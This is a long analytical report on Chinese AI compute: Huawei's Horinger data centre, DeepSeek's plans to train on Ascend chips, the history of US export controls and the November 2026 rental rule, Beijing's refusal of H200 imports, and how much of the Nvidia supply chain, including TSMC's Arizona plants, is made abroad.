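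Chinese companies also have reasons to exaggerate their use of domestic chips. Beijing wants them to use these chips, and admitting to using Nvidia's may raise questions about how the companies got them. A technical report that gives the number of chips, their utilisation and the interruptions to training is therefore much better evidence than an announcement.

### Horinger and the largest American site

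Huawei's Horinger data centre is one of the largest in China that use Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its computing power is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers estimated the site's electricity use from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the resulting chip count at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

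Colossus 2, the largest American site, has 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The 7% mentioned earlier is based on this figure. Colossus 2 also gets about two and a half times as much computing power as Horinger from each megawatt and each dollar. Epoch AI found that American companies had sites of Horinger's present size in August and September 2024, two years before Horinger did.

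Horinger should grow to about 104,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. If Colossus 2 reaches 1.8 million in early 2027, as Epoch AI projects, Horinger's computing power as a share of Colossus 2's will fall to about 6%.

Even so, Horinger could in principle handle a very large training run. At Pangu's 30% utilisation, 81,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. But the chips are in three buildings across two parts of the campus, and nobody outside Huawei seems to know whether they can work as one cluster.

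Other Chinese sites could overtake Horinger if their owners can fill them with chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report that Z.ai has finished, and partly switched on, a site for training its models with only Chinese chips. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, a full gigawatt would take about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so most of the site is probably still empty. Envision, a Chinese energy company, says its new campus at Ulanqab has room for a million accelerators, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many are installed.

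### What DeepSeek's V5 would prove

DeepSeek's V5 model is the most important test so far, because the company has already failed once with Huawei's Ascend chips and would be using them for its main model. Reports disagree about whether training has begun. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects full training in 2027. A Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend chips already. These accounts could both be right if DeepSeek is doing smaller runs before the full training run.

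If DeepSeek pretrains V5 mainly on Ascends and the model performs close to the best American models of its time, that would show that Huawei's chips, networks and software are good enough for frontier training. Other Chinese laboratories could then follow with much less risk, especially if DeepSeek publishes its methods as it has before. The result would matter less if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pretraining and Ascends only for the later stages. If DeepSeek switches back to Nvidia again, that would suggest that Huawei's software still isn't ready, even after DeepSeek spent months improving it.

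Training one frontier model on Chinese chips would not show that China has enough of them. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 58,000 Ascend 950s running at a fifth of their peak speed. That is nearly a fifth of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with fast memory in 2026, so five simultaneous runs would leave few for experiments or customers. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November to free up computing power for training, according to the Journal's sources. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the newspaper that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

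## What happened when Washington cut or reopened access?

Washington has tightened or loosened its rules on AI chips for China about half a dozen times since October 2022. Most of these changes are poor tests of how much the chips matter. The bans usually left another way to get good chips, and Chinese companies used it. When the United States offered a strong chip in 2026, Beijing kept most of the shipments out. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is the first to directly target rented chips, and any effect on Chinese models is unlikely to show before well into 2027.

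| Date | What Washington did | Main legal route left to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the best accelerators | Buying the H800, which has slower links |
| October 2023 | Restricted the H800, and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Buying the H20; renting abroad |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales | Renting abroad |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Buying the H20, if Beijing agreed; renting abroad |
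| January 2026 | Began considering H200 sales case by case | Buying the H200, if Beijing agreed; renting abroad |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | Renting from other companies |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large rentals abroad | Small rentals |

Smuggling continued throughout.

### The first two bans

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Because the H800 was itself an advanced American chip, those models don't prove that a Chinese laboratory can do without such chips, though people often cite them as proof.

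The first ban is also hard to assess because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and AI companies everywhere changed their plans. It is very difficult to tell whether a change in China was a response to the ban or to ChatGPT.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, closed the H800 gap. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the link speed test with a test of performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

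The October 2023 rule also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. It did not clearly cover Chinese companies that rented someone else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. Meta had about that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

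Chinese models' lag behind US models hasn't closely tracked changes in the export rules. On Epoch AI's measure, the lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, then shrank while the controls stayed in place. The peak came only six months after the October 2023 rule took effect, when laboratories were probably still training on chips they had bought earlier. The later narrowing coincided with the spread of reasoning models and distillation, which would have helped Chinese developers under any rules. A ban on buying chips mostly affects models released a year or more later, and by then the methods have changed too.

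Differences in spending also make the effect of export controls harder to measure. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese developers would have had fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls, so the controls explain only part of the gap in compute.

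### Did the bans make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chan argues that Chinese laboratories worked on efficiency largely because they had to. Jin and colleagues looked for this in the data and found that Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as model compression and cheaper inference after the 2022 controls. Chinese developers also made more "forks", or modifiable copies, of open language-model projects around major American policy announcements.

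The measured effect on forks is small. Projects associated with China gained 0.143 forks a week around the announcements, and American ones gained 0.012. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around the export controls, which fits the theory. But good open models were also arriving during those years, and the researchers present the result as an association. Forking a model is also very different from discovering how to train one with fewer chips.

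American laboratories, though less short of chips, have pursued many of the same efficiency gains. The bans probably did push Chinese research towards efficiency, but it is much harder to show that this made up for the lost chips.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, and in July it let the sales resume. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had changed course to keep China "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia also agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

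In September China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators had also banned H20 imports.

Three months without H20 deliveries could reveal little about how chip access affects training, because China already had a large stock of H20s and they are better suited to running finished models. Washington's decision to allow sales again was more informative, because it showed that Beijing might refuse American chips even when Chinese companies wanted them.

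### The H200 offer

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips. IFP estimated that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% higher cost.

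BIS set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The new policy covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 met both limits. It performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. A Blackwell chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s has a TPP of about 40,000, so it stayed under the ban.

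For chips below both limits, BIS would judge each application on its merits rather than presume refusal. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. Shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips, and the buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

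The offer applied only to chips going to China. BIS would still, by default, refuse a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, although that company could rent chips there from another provider.

IFP expected Chinese companies to buy heavily. It calculated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

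Beijing held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale. In December 2025, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed, and considered allowing imports only if buyers also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Washington later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But by November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

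Nvidia's accounts are consistent with small deliveries. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server had cost around $300,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the products, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University had noted that China was largely refusing delivery anyway, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

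Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. The 600,000 chips provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

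The tripled price is strong evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage Washington caused. American restrictions on better chips, Beijing's refusal of H200s and a worldwide boom in demand all pushed the price up. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese models would progress if their developers could buy chips freely.

### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies had meanwhile found a possible gap in the rules that would let them buy chips for use abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had made the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies part of a new worldwide licence system. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the new system, and some sellers then asked whether the old requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced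 Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied, but data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

Nobody has published how many chips Chinese-owned companies bought abroad that year, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes. Without that number, it is impossible to tell how much difference the guidance made.

The November 2026 rule goes much further. BIS released it on 16 November and put it into effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or one of about 20 other countries. At 16,000 TPP each, about 750 H100s or H200s would reach that threshold.

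A cluster of 750 chips is too small for frontier training. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 H800s could provide in about five months. A Chinese start-up could still train a similar model without exceeding the limit, but the model would be about two years behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

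BIS tried to stop companies from getting around the threshold. It counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two buildings, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre's operator won't tell its supplier enough about its customers, the supplier is presumed to have known about a violation. New shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports.

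The limit on Chinese clients still applies to American-owned data centres. Microsoft can import chips into Malaysia without the destination licence, but it would need permission to serve ByteDance there above the threshold.

An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users. This could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. But the exempted chips can't be used for anything else, so ByteDance couldn't train a language model on them at night, when there are fewer viewers.

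Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. By early December, the rule had therefore not yet forced most existing rentals to stop.

It is uncertain whether the rule will survive in court. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress never passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule.

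BIS now also says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering that the ban had always existed. This interpretation creates a serious legal risk for a Malaysian operator that built a data centre around one Chinese tenant, and is probably one reason suppliers and banks reacted before the 90 days were up.

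There are still ways around the rule. It applies to hardware sent to foreign countries, so it doesn't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are exploring access to American and European data centres through local firms with no visible ties to China, though insiders told the newspaper that such deals are risky and that large enough clusters are hard to find. The ban may also increase smuggling, because companies that could lawfully rent chips in Johor had less reason to smuggle them into China.

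### What Chinese companies said and did

The first visible effects were on financing and deliveries. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A Maybank analyst told the newspaper that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

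China's largest internet companies warned investors of possible delays and cutbacks. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that a future Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced computing. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for data centres.

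Companies have reasons to exaggerate such warnings, which prepare shareholders for disappointing results and blame Washington for them. They also have a political reason to play the warnings down, because Beijing wants to hear that Chinese chips can fill the gap, and executives at both companies told investors they expected to rely more on those chips. Given both pressures, the warnings are believable, but neither company said how long the delay would be or how many chips it would lose.

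Analysts were more definite. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis said the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". The Maybank analyst expected new models to arrive significantly more slowly and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called this the darkest hour for Chinese AI models in an essay that circulated widely before it was taken down. These are all forecasts. The founder of a firm that only builds applications on existing models said such firms have barely noticed, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.

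Several Chinese laboratories have had to limit access for users, but most of the known cases came before the rule. After releasing GLM-4.7 in December 2025, Z.ai capped daily sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their previous level, according to the Asia Society. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of K3.1 Pro. These cases show that the companies did not have enough chips to serve customers when demand was high. American laboratories have run short too, so a cap on sign-ups is weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

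DeepSeek introduced limits on its chatbot in mid-November, including a cap on the length of documents it will read, at almost the same time as the new rule began. Despite the timing, the limits may have had nothing to do with the rule, since existing rentals could continue.

Chinese AI lab leaders had complained about chips long before then. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. His own hedge fund was financing DeepSeek, so he had no outside investors to prepare for bad news, which makes his remark more persuasive than most of what executives say on earnings calls.

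If the November rule cut off all of China's rented chips, the lag formula suggests it would add roughly two to five months to the Chinese lag. The range depends on how fast compute grows and how much shared progress in methods helps. Before the rule, IFP expected China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 2.8 million rented ones. Without those, China would have 6 million, and America's advantage would be about 1.5 times as large. The effect should be smaller if BIS grants licences or Chinese companies find replacements, and larger for a laboratory that did nearly all its training on rented chips.

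Even a five-month change would be hard to attribute to the rule. Nvidia stopped H200 shipments the same week, American laboratories were making their models harder to distil, and Malaysia was preparing to make data centres disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Selling chips or denying them

Huang argues for selling to China because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and CUDA will stay dependent on them. If Washington cuts them off, he says, they will take their money and engineering help to Huawei, which will become a rival everywhere. The Trump administration used a version of this argument for the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

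Beijing's refusal of the H200 seriously weakens that argument, because selling chips can't keep a country dependent if its government won't let them in. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably made Beijing less willing to accept them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already concluded that the H200 policy did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips.

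Huang could fairly reply that the offer came too late. By 2026 Chinese companies had seen Washington ban the H800, approve the H20, ban it and approve it again, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that the H200 would stay available. China might have responded differently to an offer of free trade in 2021. The Asia Society stresses that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, but Chan thinks American restrictions turned that ambition into an emergency programme. Both are probably right, and we can't tell from the H200 episode how much slower the programme would have been without the controls.

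The financial case for selling chips to China looks weak for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would have no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If so, selling chips to China mostly leaves fewer for those customers.

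IFP opposes selling AI chips to China. It argues that China can't make enough accelerators to meet demand, so each imported chip adds to the country's total instead of replacing a Chinese one. It also argues that sales won't slow China's chipmakers, because Beijing will support them with purchasing mandates in any case. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations draws a similar conclusion from his estimates of Huawei's output.

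IFP correctly predicted that Beijing would protect its chipmakers and that Chinese companies would want the H200, but it wrongly expected Beijing to allow H200 imports because China had no comparable chip. If imports had no effect on the Chinese chip industry, Beijing would have had little industrial reason to block them. Chinese officials apparently thought that plentiful Nvidia chips would weaken the effort to make Chinese ones work, which is close to what Huang says.

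Beijing may have blocked the H200 more to improve Chinese software than to boost chip production. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to the Maybank analyst. Blocking the H200 could hardly increase SMIC's output in 2026, but it could make Chinese engineers spend the year fixing Huawei's software, which would help later. Beijing's motives are partly guesswork, and it may also have wanted leverage in trade talks or simply distrusted American hardware.

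A third group thinks that controls can't work for long, because Chinese developers will smuggle chips, rent them or find ways to need fewer. Chan, who holds a moderate version of this view, told Congress that controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but were unlikely to halt it, and that they might speed up Chinese chipmaking over the longer run. The price of an H200 server is evidence against the stronger version. Buyers paid three times the previous year's price, which they wouldn't have done if smugglers could supply as many chips as Chinese companies wanted or if better algorithms had made the chips unnecessary.

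Beijing seems to have reached a compromise of its own. In July, according to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running their models. 200,000 H200s could handle almost seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. This policy would let China's best laboratories keep training on American hardware while most of the inference market went to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

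## How much of the American chip supply is made abroad?

The Nvidia chips that the United States restricts and China rations are American mainly in their design. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make nearly all of the processors and most of the memory, and plants in Taiwan package them together. The main exception is a TSMC plant in Phoenix, Arizona, which makes processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But as of early December 2026, TSMC had no American plant to package those dies, and the United States made almost none of the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

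### Following a Blackwell

A Blackwell chip starts as a blank silicon wafer, quite possibly from Japan, since the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's supply. Japanese companies also make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints the circuit. When TSMC moved its first machines into Arizona in December 2022, it named six long-standing equipment suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States, ASML and ASM from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. A fab (chip factory) needs Dutch lithography machines and American tools whether it is in Phoenix or Taiwan.

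TSMC makes the processor dies. It produces over 90% of the world's advanced chips and makes almost all of its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. In October 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025) noted that the company had just celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona won't have in volume until 2027.

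Very little of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips is made in the United States. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, put SK Hynix at 57% of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung at 22% and Micron at 21%. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

TSMC then packages the parts in Taiwan. Its planned packaging plant in Arizona will be its first abroad, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Finally, companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly Texas. Server assembly is the easiest stage to move because it doesn't need a fab's clean rooms or lithography machines.

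| Stage | Where it happens | Latest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | ASML makes all of them | Epoch AI |
| Advanced processor dies | Taiwan, some in Arizona | TSMC makes over 90% | CNBC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, some in Taiwan and Japan | South Korean companies earn 79% of revenue | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | All of TSMC's own | UDN |
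| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas | Taiwanese companies build about 90% of AI servers | Taiwan's government |

The shares of TSMC, the South Korean memory makers and the server builders are calculated by company, so they don't directly measure the share of work done in each country.

Processor dies account for only 13% of American chip designers' component spending, according to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, though they get most of the political attention. If factories in Arizona made every die and factories in Asia did everything else, American factories would receive only that 13%. In March 2025 TSMC said its packaging plants would "complete the domestic AI supply chain", but that claim leaves out memory, the most expensive component.

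### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Phoenix in 2020. According to TSMC, the plan has grown to $265 billion and includes six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, plus several more fabs and packaging plants added in July 2026. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December. TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

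The final number of Arizona fabs isn't settled. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes ten fabs and two packaging plants. But in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an analyst that the latest $100 billion would pay for "probably" four or more plants, counting fabs and packaging together (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

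Only one of the fabs was operating in December 2026:

| Arizona plant | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2- and 1.6-nanometre | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2-nanometre family | Early construction | No date |
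| Fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | By 2029 |

TSMC has moved some of these dates forward. The second fab's date comes from the company's October earnings call, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that equipment should start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. The second fab needs roughly a year from the arrival of equipment to volume production, so late 2028 looks feasible for the third. UDN also gives 2028 as the earliest date, although TSMC's website gives only the end of the decade.

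Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first fab in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. In *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (2026), Pollard and Brown of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the fab's capacity at up to 24,000 wafers a month, which they calculate is 2.3% of the world's advanced wafers.

The 2.3% figure probably understates Arizona's share of the most modern chips. If 24,000 wafers a month are 2.3% of the total, the total is about 1 million a month. All of TSMC's fabs, including those for decades-old processes, can handle only about 1.4 million. So the total must include many chips far less advanced than a Blackwell.

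At 24,000 wafers a month, the plant could make the dies for roughly 5.2 million Nvidia Blackwells a year, close to the 5.9 million accelerators of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. A wafer holds about 60 Blackwell dies, and each Blackwell uses two. If 60% of the dies are usable, including some that Nvidia sells with faulty sections switched off, each wafer yields enough for 18 Blackwells.

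But Nvidia has to share Arizona's capacity with other customers. If Apple's 100 million chips average 100 square millimetres and 90% of them work, they take up about 14,500 wafers a month. The remaining 9,500 would be enough for 2 million Blackwells a year if AMD and the other customers got none, so Arizona probably makes well under a third of Nvidia's dies. By this estimate, AI still needs surprisingly few wafers, and a couple of American fabs could cover a large part of Nvidia's current demand for processor dies.

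### A few years behind Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona plants get each process later than its plants in Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before it expects to do so in Phoenix. The delay should be shorter for 2-nanometre chips. Two sites in Taiwan began producing them in volume in the last quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so Arizona would be about three years behind if its third fab opens in late 2028.

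In April 2025, Taiwan's parliament barred TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*. TSMC can therefore move a process to the United States only once it has a newer one in Taiwan. It plans to start making 1.4-nanometre chips in Taiwan in 2028, which would allow it to make 2- and 1.6-nanometre chips in Arizona. It also intends to bring the 1.4-nanometre process to Phoenix eventually.

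The delay matters less for AI chips than for phones, because Nvidia doesn't usually need the latest process. Nvidia adopted the 3-nanometre process for Rubin more than three years after TSMC introduced it.

The Arizona chips seem to be as good as Taiwan's. The first fab's yields are comparable, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, though that claim presumably comes from TSMC. Cost is a bigger problem. NOWnews reports that TSMC expects its overseas fabs, which include those in Japan as well as Arizona, to reduce its gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four points later. Two points of its expected revenue is about $3.5 billion a year, which TSMC can easily afford with a gross margin of 66%.

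TSMC's earlier American venture, WaferTech in Washington state, went worse than Arizona. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called it "a series of ugly surprises". According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, WaferTech took four years to run normally, and its margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on the same products. Arizona reached good yields sooner, and customers short of chips are now willing to pay more.

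### Why Arizona's dies fly to Taiwan

In CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", TSMC bonds the processor dies and memory stacks to the silicon interposer. TSMC or a partner then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server. TSMC built its CoWoS plants in Taiwan because nearly all the dies came from there.

Flying the wafers back is cheap relative to their value, since each one carries enough dies for about 18 Blackwells, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Building a packaging plant takes years, and there was little reason to have one in Arizona until the state produced dies in quantity.

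In April 2026, a substantial share of the chips TSMC made in Arizona was still going to Taiwan for packaging, according to a Reuters report cited by 정 in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters that the company wanted to have CoWoS packaging and 3D stacking in Arizona by 2029. Little had changed by December, when GeekRadar reported that TSMC had begun early construction work on the packaging plant in 2026 but hadn't announced which products it would package.

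Amkor, an American packaging company, should be ready sooner. It plans to finish the first phase of its own Arizona plant in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. In June TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand packaging in the state, according to Joseph Chen (2026), in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*. In September Amkor announced a second phase that would nearly triple its clean-room space and bring the total investment to about $12 billion. It said customers had already committed to more than the first phase's capacity. Amkor doesn't expect to finish building the second phase until the end of 2029.

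Even after Amkor's plant opens in 2028, the United States may not be able to package a whole Nvidia chip. UDN reports that Amkor will do a simpler kind of packaging for Apple and help with the second step of CoWoS, which mounts the joined processor and memory on a substrate. TSMC would keep the first step, which joins them. If so, many of Nvidia's dies will still be flown to Taiwan until TSMC opens its own packaging plant in the United States.

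Intel could provide an earlier alternative. Its EMIB-T packaging connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, though it also does some in Asia. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that orders were growing and Intel was preparing to increase production for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

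Wei welcomed the competition in July, because a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth and extra packaging would let TSMC sell more wafers. But in October he said TSMC didn't intend to give business away, and hinted that it would help customers if Intel couldn't deliver. EMIB-T seems promising, but Intel hasn't yet shown that it can package large AI chips in the quantities Nvidia needs.

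### Grants, tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

The US government has used subsidies and tariffs to bring chipmaking back to the United States. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the Commerce Department had committed $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC's share was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*.

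The grant was worth about 10% of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend on its first three fabs, but only 2.5% of its current $265 billion plan. A tax credit matters more. In 2025, Congress raised it to 35% of a company's eligible spending on factories and equipment. Under the law at that time, a project had to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which gives companies a good reason to start building early.

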